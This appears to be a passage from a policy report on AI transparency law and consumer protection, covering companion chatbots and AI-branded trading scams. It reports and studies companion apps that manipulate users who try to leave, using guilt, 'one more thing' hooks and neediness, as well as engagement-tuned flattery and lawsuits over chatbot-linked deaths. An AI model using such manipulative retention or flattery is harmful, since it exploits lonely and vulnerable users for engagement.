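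Lauren Willis, another American law professor, argues that firms will find a way to defeat a rule that conflicts with their interests, however carefully regulators word it. Her main example, which ASIC and AFM retell, is an American rule that barred banks from charging overdraft fees on certain card payments unless the customer had agreed to the service. The banks renamed overdrafts "account protector" or "bounce protection", added a button to cash machines that let customers agree in seconds, and phoned the customers most likely to overdraw. Because the rule protected customers who did nothing, it was stronger than disclosure, and a warning would be even easier for banks to get around.

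Willis's argument explains why the payday experiment, in which the lender had agreed to cooperate, may overstate what a permanent rule would achieve. The argument applies less where the seller can't control the message. A restaurant owner can't change the letter grade in the window, and a firm that has to publish its loss percentage can't choose the number, though it can still hire someone to call customers and argue that the number doesn't apply to them.

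Her solution is to judge firms by results rather than prescribe the wording of their warnings. A regulator would test a sample of real customers and hold the firm responsible if too many misunderstood what they had bought. A firm that buried its warning or contradicted it over the phone would fail, so it would have to use its sales skills to explain the product. The regulator would have to pay for the testing and decide how much misunderstanding is too much, and it could test only the firms and customers it could find.

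## What must AI firms tell their users?

AI transparency rules legally require AI firms to tell users, the public or an authority something about their systems. Most of these rules prescribe a statement without testing what users understand from it, an approach that Willis expects firms to defeat. The most common kind requires a machine notice, which tells users they are dealing with an AI and not a person. As of December 2026, the rules that matter most to ordinary users are in the EU's AI Act and in state laws in New York and California.

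| What the firm must disclose | To whom | Where |
|---|---|---|
| That the user is dealing with an AI | Users | EU, New York, California, Utah, Maine |
| That AI made or altered some content | People who see it, and software that checks it | EU, California, New York (adverts) |
| A product's limits or risks | Users | California (companion chatbots and minors) |
| Advertising or other commercial interests | Users | Utah (mental health chatbots), general consumer law |
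| Safety practices and incidents | The public and authorities | California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |

None of these rules requires a firm to publish how its users fare, whereas CFD sellers must publish the share of accounts that lose money.

### Machine notices in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. If the system interacts directly with people, the provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the first interaction. The duty also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

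A provider doesn't have to give the notice if the AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 50*. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) allows this exception only if an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt". People must recognize the AI in front of them, not just know that chatbots exist. A looser reading would excuse most chatbots, because most people who open one know what it is. A provider also can't use the exception if the public includes children, elderly people or others to whom the AI would be less obvious. A code-review tool sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a lifelike robot pet does not. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, a chatbot that recommends products in an online shop usually doesn't qualify either.

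The Commission also rejected notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, rely on the word "assistant", or make a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI". A rule this specific should prevent tricks like that of Australian payday lenders, who moved their compulsory warning to the bottom of the page.

One prominent notice before the first conversation will usually be enough. The Commission expects riskier systems, such as AI companions and those that give financial, legal or health advice, to need periodic reminders too, but it sets no interval. The system must also identify itself whenever a user asks or seems confused about what it is.

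These guidelines interpret the law and do not add to it, so a court could still read "obvious" more generously. The European Commission approved a draft on 20 July 2026, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until translations were ready. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered the translations and described the guidelines as adopted.

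The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the Article 50 requirement to tell users they are dealing with a machine. Its only change to the timing of Article 50 was to give systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to start marking the content they generate. That period has ended, so the whole article now applies.

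Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger ones the Act calls small mid-caps, the limit is the lower of the two figures. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office handles chatbots whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A companion app that runs on another company's model would normally fall to a national authority, much as licensed binary options firms did. Users can complain to an authority, and since July 2026 consumer organizations have been able to bring collective cases under the Act.

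### Companion chatbots in New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog. The two laws differ on when firms must show users a notice and on who can take action if they don't.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires an operator to tell all users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though it need not appear there more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Someone who talks to a companion continuously for seven hours should therefore see it three times. Someone who opens the app ten times in a day for 20 minutes each uses it for more than three hours but may see the notice only once, unless a court treats the ten conversations as one. Gothamist's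 *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* reported that state legislator Alex Bores defended the reminder as a way to interrupt the growth of emotional attachment.

California's rule for adults is much weaker. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025), an operator must tell adults they are talking to an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise believe the chatbot was human. The law sets no interval for repeating this notice. The operator must always tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI, and at least every three hours it must remind them of this and suggest a break. An operator that never asks users' ages may therefore owe these reminders to few of the children who use its product.

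| | EU | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the notice | Everyone, unless the AI is obvious | Everyone | Adults who would otherwise be misled, and all known minors |
| How often | At the start, with reminders in riskier uses | At the start and every three hours | Every three hours for known minors, no interval for adults |
| Who can act | Authorities and consumer organizations | The state attorney general | People injured by a violation |
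| Money at stake | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

New York's penalties go to a suicide prevention fund, and users can't sue under the law, according to the law firm Manatt. In California, only users injured by a violation can sue, and they can recover their lawyers' fees. If a violation contributed to a serious injury, the actual damages could be far above $1,000.

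The two states also define companion chatbots differently. California covers any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations, unless people use it only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. New York excludes systems that people use "primarily" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. California's law would probably cover a general assistant that most people use for work and some use for company, but New York's might not.

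An early, stronger version of SB 243, which the California State Assembly analyzed, would have required operators to take reasonable steps against designs that manipulate users' emotions to keep them engaged, and to give every user a notice every three hours. The enacted law contains no rule on manipulative design. Late amendments limited the regular reminders to known minors and replaced outside audits with reports by the operators. The bill lost some supporters as a result, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature.

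### Other state notices

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* places these two laws among the first on companion chatbots, in a broader wave of state bills. Maine and Utah took different approaches in 2025. Maine's law covers ordinary commerce and bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is a person, unless they give clear notice. Violations count as an unfair trade practice.

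Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before a user's first use, again if the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. This timing suits people who come back after a break, unlike New York's, which suits people who stay for hours.

### Labels on generated content

Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, so that software can detect where the content came from. Businesses and other professional users, which the Act calls "deployers", must visibly label deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that someone could take for genuine. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Deployers must tell people when they are exposed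 to systems that recognize emotions or sort people by their physical characteristics.

A fraudster who uses a fake video of a celebrity to advertise a trading scheme must by law label it. He will ignore that duty, as Yukom's staff ignored the law when they invented names for themselves. The hidden marks are more promising because he doesn't have to add them himself. If he used a tool that marks its output, a social media company could detect the video before anyone saw it. But companies that just host content are not deployers, and the Commission only encourages them to preserve marks and help people detect AI-made content. He could also use a tool that adds no marks, or remove them.

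American states have passed narrower labeling rules. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark AI-made images, audio and video and to offer a free tool that detects their own content. In 2025 lawmakers delayed its start to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply. A New York law signed in December 2025 requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers.

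### Limits, risks and commercial interests

A notice that users are talking to a machine leaves out how often the machine is wrong and who pays for its recommendations, and few transparency rules require that information. California requires operators to warn that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". The warning omits what could go wrong and for whom, so it resembles the old "capital at risk" line more than a published loss percentage.

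Commercial interests matter because advice can be a disguised sale. Binary options salespeople claimed to represent their customers while working for firms that gained from customers' losses. A chatbot that recommends a loan because the lender pays its owner a commission has a similar conflict of interest, and Article 50 does not require the provider to disclose it. The Commission's guidelines come closest by requiring AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, to disclose on whose behalf they act. This helps people who receive messages from somebody else's agent, but it doesn't tell users whether their own agent favors certain shops.

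In Utah, a mental health chatbot may promote a product in conversation only if it identifies the promotion as an advert and discloses any business relationship behind it. The company also can't choose which adverts to show someone based on what they have told the chatbot. Outside that small field, users depend on general consumer law and the rules for particular industries, such as those on financial marketing.

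### Reports on safety practices

Another group of laws covers the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and control severe risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes both laws. Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

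These documents tell a consumer little about a particular product. SB 53 concerns catastrophes, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, so a chatbot talking a pensioner out of her savings is not a reportable incident. A small company that builds a companion or trading app on someone else's model has no duties under these laws. The most useful document for a buyer may be the report that SB 53 requires with each new model, which lists the model's intended uses and general restrictions, though its most likely readers are researchers, journalists and officials. Under the EU's separate rules for makers of general-purpose models, most of the required information likewise goes to authorities and to companies that build on the models.

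California's companion chatbot law also requires public reporting, but on a narrower subject. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for responding to suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports. A high number of referrals could mean that a chatbot detects distress well, that many of its users are in distress, or that it refers people who don't need help. The reports do not include the number of cases the chatbot missed. CFD loss percentages are easier to interpret because they measure what happened to customers.

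### Duties that are not disclosure

Some of these laws require firms to do more than inform people. New York requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service, according to Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. California has a similar requirement and makes operators publish details of their protocols. California also requires them to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing known minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Utah restricts the sale of users' health information, and Illinois has prohibited AI from providing therapy since August 2025.

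Article 5 of the EU's AI Act goes further. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or poverty. Under the Digital Omnibus, another ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

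### The general ban on deception

In the United States, an older rule, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans deceptive practices in commerce, and it covers AI products whatever notices they carry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out the legal test in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the misleading point is "material", meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. A firm can mislead by what it states or by what it leaves out. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the firm intended to deceive.

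Suppose an app's advert promises messages from a licensed counselor, but an AI writes them. A reasonable reader would probably believe the promise, and many people would choose differently if they knew the truth, so the advert meets both parts of the test. Disclosing the AI after sign-up would not necessarily fix this. Under the FTC's policy, fine print may fail to correct a misleading claim, because the FTC judges the overall impression. If a firm aims its product at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.

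Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), a practice can be misleading even if every fact in it is correct, provided its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Hiding a commercial purpose can also be misleading. A firm whose chatbot presents paid recommendations as impartial could therefore break EU law, even though Article 50 of the AI Act does not require it to disclose the payment.

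Complying with a transparency rule does not protect an AI firm from liability under other laws. The European Commission states in its guidelines that meeting the requirements of Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not indicate that a system is lawful, and California's law on companion chatbots leaves all other legal duties in place.

A firm may pass the deception test and still harm its customers. In the legal trade in binary options, a firm that truthfully stated that customers would win €80 or lose €100 might have deceived nobody, yet most of its customers lost money. A companion chatbot that openly identifies itself as an AI but encourages a lonely person to spend eight hours a day with it may also not be deceptive. Section 5 of the FTC Act separately bans unfair practices, which can include practices that cause serious harm without deception, if consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm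 and the benefits do not outweigh it.

Enforcement usually comes after people have lost money. The FTC can order a firm to stop, but it generally can't fine it for a first violation of Section 5 alone. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's quickest way to get refunds through the courts. Consumers can't sue under Section 5 themselves, although most states have laws against deception that let them sue.

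## Do reminders that it is a machine protect users of AI companions?

Lawmakers in New York and California try to protect users of AI companions, chatbots that offer friendship, romance or emotional support, partly by requiring notices that the chatbot is a machine. A notice helps someone who doesn't know they are talking to software. Most companion users do know, so a reminder can protect them only if it changes how attached they become or how long they use the companion. Researchers have barely tested whether it does.

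A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least about four in five companion users did too. Companion users reported more loneliness than other respondents, though a single survey can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Young Life, a Christian youth organization, found a similar share of users in 11 countries. Most of those users said that opening up to the chatbot was easier than talking to certain friends or family members, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

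These figures probably include both people who have tried a general assistant for company and people who spend hours a day on a dedicated companion app. The number of dedicated apps is growing quickly. American Action Forum, a US policy institute, counts 337 that earn revenue, 128 of them released in 2025.

### How companion firms earn money

Companion firms sell advertising, subscriptions and in-app extras. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, argue that all three reward firms for keeping people engaged. Advertising does so most directly, because longer conversations leave room for more adverts. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee who chats more costs more to serve and brings in no extra revenue, but an attached subscriber is less likely to cancel.

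Some firms charge for intimacy. Replika, an app that gives each user one lasting companion, sold erotic role-play, and when it removed the feature in 2023, users reacted with something like grief. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes other apps that let users unlock new abilities by chatting more often, or that make the companion seem to need a daily visit. Platforms also train their systems on signals such as time spent and return visits, which pushes the systems toward flattery, according to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026).

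Companion firms have a weaker conflict of interest with their customers than binary options sellers, who gained what their customers lost. A companion firm can profit from a user whose life the product improves, as a gym can. Its interests conflict with the user's when the user would be better off going to bed, meeting a friend or canceling the subscription.

### What users can be deceived about

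Researchers at Data & Society, an American research institute, spent more than a year studying how people use chatbots for emotional support. According to the institute's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, participants generally knew they were talking to a machine and found comfort in it anyway. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) reports the same pattern in online discussions.

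One user described in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year. The user fully recognized that it was not human, but still felt rejected and grieved when an update made its replies more distant. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, compares companions with the Tamagotchi, a toy pet that prompted its owners to respond to its needs, though few of them can have thought it was alive.

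Users are more likely to be wrong about other things, such as whether the companion has feelings, than about whether it is a machine. A person can know that software wrote "I missed you" and still half believe it. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a human voice, face or apparent personality can lead users to attribute feelings and needs to a system. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) describes New York's reminder as stating that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion," but the enacted text requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human.

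Users may also think a companion keeps the conversation going out of affection, when the firm has tuned it to retain customers.

They may also overestimate how private their conversations are. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher whom Higley interviewed, points out that companion platforms are not legally bound to confidentiality as therapists are. Developers have a commercial reason to keep the conversations, because intimate chats help them train more engaging models. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports that 354 people who used chatbots for emotional support did not fully understand the privacy controls available to them.

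Users may not notice design choices that prolong their use. Researchers have measured one of these, the reply a companion gives when its user tries to leave.

### What companions reply when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to chatbots before closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later" and found them in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations. The figure rose above half among the longest conversations, so the most engaged users were the most likely to signal to the app that they were about to leave.

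The researchers then tested six popular companion apps 200 times each. In each test, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two coders judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies | Shows adverts | Sells paid extras |
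|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The researchers compared these with Flourish, a wellness app with nothing to sell, run by a public benefit corporation. Flourish's result fits the idea that revenue drives the manipulation, but Chai carried adverts and still had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. The audit can't show that a firm intended these replies. On three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover may beg the user to stay without any instruction from the company. The firm still benefits from such replies and could filter them out.

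De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each talked for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
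| Wants to say "one more thing" first | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to need the user and exist only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the polite one did. People who received the "one more thing" message stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment, and the pushier messages made some people angry enough to write back. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75% of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% had been polite about it.

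The researchers had told all the participants that they would be talking to an AI companion, which was in effect a machine notice at the start. The tactics worked anyway, so the notice clearly did not remove their effect. It might have weakened it, but the experiment didn't compare people who had the notice with people who did not.

The effect was also small, at most 82 extra seconds, among paid participants who had talked to Jessie for 15 minutes. An app can use these tactics at every goodbye, and a user who has talked to the same companion for a year may find them harder to ignore, or may have learned to ignore them. The tactics also carry some risk for firms. In a later experiment, they made people more likely to feel manipulated, want to quit and speak badly of the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. The "one more thing" message kept people longest and annoyed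 almost nobody, so market pressure alone probably won't remove it.

### Do companions make people less lonely?

Whether people would benefit from shorter conversations depends on how the conversations affect them. The main evidence that talking to companions helps comes from an earlier study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one part, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Companions reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than other technological remedies, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Participants had expected a much smaller effect. De Freitas led both this study and the one on manipulation, so neither seems biased for or against the industry.

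Longer studies have been less encouraging. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues assigned 296 first-year students to text daily for two weeks with a chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student, or to write a short journal entry. The chatbot was designed to be highly supportive, but it helped less than the random student. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. The word games were more habit-forming than the companion. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

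The largest experiment, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), asked half of a group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the number of participants as 12,365. Those who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the comparison group, and they ate more dinners alone.

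The French result is strong evidence about what happens when ordinary people start discussing their private lives with an AI. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion app, because the participants were asked to talk and could use any AI tool. Being asked to do this every day might also have drawn their attention to loneliness they already felt, but that would not obviously explain why they ate dinner alone more often.

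Studies that follow people without assigning them a chatbot can cover longer periods. A 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries found that using chatbots for company predicted later loneliness on a one-question measure. On a broader measure of social connection, it found only the reverse, that people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more. Hedrih (2026) summarized the study as evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots and may become lonelier. Aalto University researchers also found short-term comfort and signs of long-term harm over a two-year period, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

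These findings are consistent with AI companions comforting people during conversations and, for some users, replacing time with others. The benefit may be larger for people with few alternatives. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. A housebound person may be talking to a chatbot instead of watching television, while a student may be doing so instead of seeing friends. A reminder that pushed both of them to log off could help the student and hurt the housebound person.

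### What tests of machine notices have found

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, by the German psychologists Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), is the best test of a machine notice. University students spent 15 minutes online exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner of the same gender. Either real students or PaLM 2, a Google language model, had written the partner's answers in advance. The researchers told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which had written the answers, so any difference between these two groups came from the label.

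Among the 334 students in this comparison, those who saw the AI label felt less close to their partner afterward, averaging 3.72 against 4.17 for those who saw the human label. The difference is small, about a quarter of the typical spread between individuals. Closeness still rose by about 1.0 points during the conversation under the AI label, compared with 1.2 under the human label. The AI label seems mostly to have reduced effort, since students who thought they were writing to an AI gave answers about 8% shorter.

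A single notice therefore has some effect, at least on people who would otherwise believe they were talking to a person. When the students thought every partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to the real students after deep conversations. Someone who hides an AI behind a human profile benefits from doing so, and a notice that the partner is a machine reduces that benefit.

Companion users already know they are talking to a machine, as the students with the AI label did, so a reminder gives them no new information. The study also excluded anyone with mental health difficulties, which probably removed many of the people lawmakers most want to protect.

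No published trial appears to have spent days or weeks reminding users that a chatbot is a machine, or to have tested such reminders on people who already had an AI companion. None appears to have measured their effect on time spent, loneliness or the risk of self-harm. The closest evidence is about disclaimers in general. *CompanionSim* (2026) cites studies in which standard disclaimers often had little effect in real use.

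A trial of reminders would not be hard to run. Bertrand and Morse tested their payday loan messages by changing the envelopes in 77 stores. A company that offers AI companions could show reminders to a random half of its users in places where no law requires them, then compare the two groups a month later. Companies with users in New York, where reminders are already compulsory, have some of the relevant data.

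Reminders could also work by interrupting the conversation, as Alex Bores argued in New York, and a pause can help even when the user already knows the companion is a machine. But the companion speaks next, much as a binary options salesperson did after a risk warning. If the user takes the reminder as a cue to leave and says goodbye, the companion may try to keep them talking by saying there is one more thing.

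### Could reminders do harm?

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Campos-Castillo argue in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* (February 2026) that repeated reminders may be harmful. UW-Milwaukee summarizes their argument in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They cite evidence that people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they know they are talking to a machine. They add that many people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond that lawmakers hope to weaken.

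Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's second concern is distress. Some users draw real support from a companion and are saddened that it is artificial. Reminding an isolated person that their only confidant isn't human may leave them feeling more alone. They fear that, in the most extreme case, a vulnerable person might think of suicide as a way to join the companion, and they point to a young person who died and whose final message expressed that wish. They want research on the wording and timing of reminders rather than an end to them, and they expect reminders to be less risky when the conversation is less emotional.

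The argument's claim that knowledge does not prevent attachment has good support, including from the German experiment. Its claim that reminders would make people confide more is doubtful, because a person who knows that the chatbot is a machine has already decided how much to tell it. In the German experiment, the AI label did not change how much people revealed about themselves, although the students had only 15 minutes and a fixed list of questions. The risk of suicide is the most serious concern and has the least evidence. One message shows that a young person had the wish, but not what effect a reminder would have had. Nobody has shown that reminders are safe for such users either.

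No formal reply to the paper seems to have appeared, but others who write about these laws disagree with parts of it. A Tech Policy Press article, written while California's bill was pending, suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are riskiest. Both positions are reasonable guesses, because attachment forms in intimate conversations and an interruption would matter most there, whether it helped or harmed. The article agrees with them that knowing a system is artificial can increase trust. The Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge also doubted that disclosure under California's law would achieve much.

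A different notice might avoid some of these problems. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes that platforms tell new users that, over time, the conversations may reduce their preference for human company. Unlike a reminder that the chatbot is a machine, this would tell most people something they don't know, and it would reach them before they became attached. It would also cover people who drift into emotional conversations with a general assistant, which rules on companion apps don't address. Nobody has tested such a notice, and studies still disagree about the risk it would describe.

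### Fines, lawsuits and what firms changed

Authorities and families have acted against companion firms mostly under older laws. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a €5 million fine and a 67-page FTC complaint, all within 14 months.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Replika removed erotic role-play the same month. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million because the company had lacked a proper legal basis for using the data and had not checked users' ages adequately. Luka had added an age check after the 2023 order, but the authority found it still deficient. The case did not depend on whether users knew that Replika was a machine.

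In September 2025, the US FTC opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they test for harm, make money from engagement and inform users and parents of the risks. The FTC is using a power to study an industry without accusing anyone, so the inquiry can't by itself lead to a fine. A separate FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, reported in CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, concerns the wider dangers of AI to consumers.

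In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of its characters. The app already displayed a notice with every chat saying that everything the characters said was made up. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no court decided whether the notice was an adequate warning.

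Makers of general assistants face similar claims. A California lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft alleges that ChatGPT played a role in encouraging a mentally ill man in Connecticut to kill his mother and himself.

Character.AI first responded to the Garcia lawsuit with more disclosure. It revised its disclaimer to remind users that the AI was not a real person and added a notification for anyone who had been on the platform for an hour. About a year later, in November 2025, it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. By then it faced several lawsuits and the FTC's inquiry, so the change does not prove that the reminders had failed. The company has not published figures on how users responded to them.

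## Do warnings protect buyers of AI trading products?

An AI trading product is software or a service sold with the claim that AI will pick or make profitable trades. It is the closest successor to the binary option, because the seller finds customers online, promises quick gains and often controls the screen on which customers watch their results. Unlike most users of AI companions, who know they are talking to an AI, buyers often can't tell whether the AI, the trading or even the company is real.

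Whether warnings protect buyers depends largely on who is selling, and three kinds of seller can run much the same advert. Some are criminals with no AI and no trades behind the website. Others offer real software or a real advisory service but make false claims about its AI or its profits. The third kind are licensed firms that use AI to choose investments, under the same rules as other advisers and brokers.

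### One fraud from advert to refused withdrawal

In its *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025), the SEC accused three crypto trading platforms and four investment clubs of taking at least $14 million from Americans between January 2024 and January 2025. No trial has tested these allegations.

The scheme began with adverts on social media, some of which used deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals. People who responded joined a WhatsApp group, where a "professor" commented on the markets and an "assistant" dealt with members day to day. Both sent trading tips that they falsely attributed to AI "signals". Some members posted screenshots of winning trades, and at least some of these members appear to have been part of the fraud.

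The professor then told members to open accounts with a platform called Morocoin, Berge or Cirkor. The platforms' websites displayed live crypto prices and account balances. Cirkor claimed to have licenses from the SEC and the National Futures Association, which oversees US futures firms, but it had neither. Customers sent crypto, wired money to supposed "merchants" or handed cash to a courier, and the same amount appeared in their accounts, but no trading took place.

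The professor next offered customers new crypto tokens as the best way to earn more if they seemed to be winning, or to recover their losses if they seemed to be losing. One token, NNET, supposedly came from a company developing humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, but the company did not exist. The professor promised "a 0 risk advantage and 100% explosive profits", and an assistant in another club predicted a gain of at least 500% in a week. One customer gave a courier $50,000 for NNET and later believed he had made about $300,000.

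Customers who tried to withdraw had to pay a fee first, or the platform would supposedly freeze their accounts. Most of the losses came from these fees and from the money customers added to buy tokens.

### What AI has changed

Nearly every stage matches the binary options scheme, including the invented expert, the early gains, the pressure to deposit more and the refused withdrawal. One difference is that Spot Option's bonus terms gave sellers an excuse to keep customers' money, while a withdrawal fee makes customers pay again. Scammers also still offer victims false refunds. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 10,516 complaints about such recovery scams in crypto cases, with losses of $1.4 billion, though that sum may include money lost in the original fraud.

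AI has made it much cheaper to look trustworthy. Banc de Binary had to sponsor football clubs, but scammers can now make a deepfake of a famous person for almost nothing. An 86-year-old woman in Ontario lost more than C$900,000 to a fake crypto platform that used a deepfake of Canada's prime minister, as Foran (2026) reported in *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam*.

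AI has also changed how scammers talk to customers. Yukom needed staff who spoke its customers' languages and could call them one at a time. According to the FBI, scammers now use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations that each look different to the recipient. But the criminal groups behind most crypto investment scams still rely on trafficked people as forced labor. In the Morocoin case, the trading signals that attracted customers used no AI, and the only working AI that the SEC described was in the adverts.

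### Cases and outcomes

In January 2024, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) warned the public that AI can't predict the future, in a notice titled *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines*. Morocoin's first adverts appeared at about the same time, and the scheme ran for another year.

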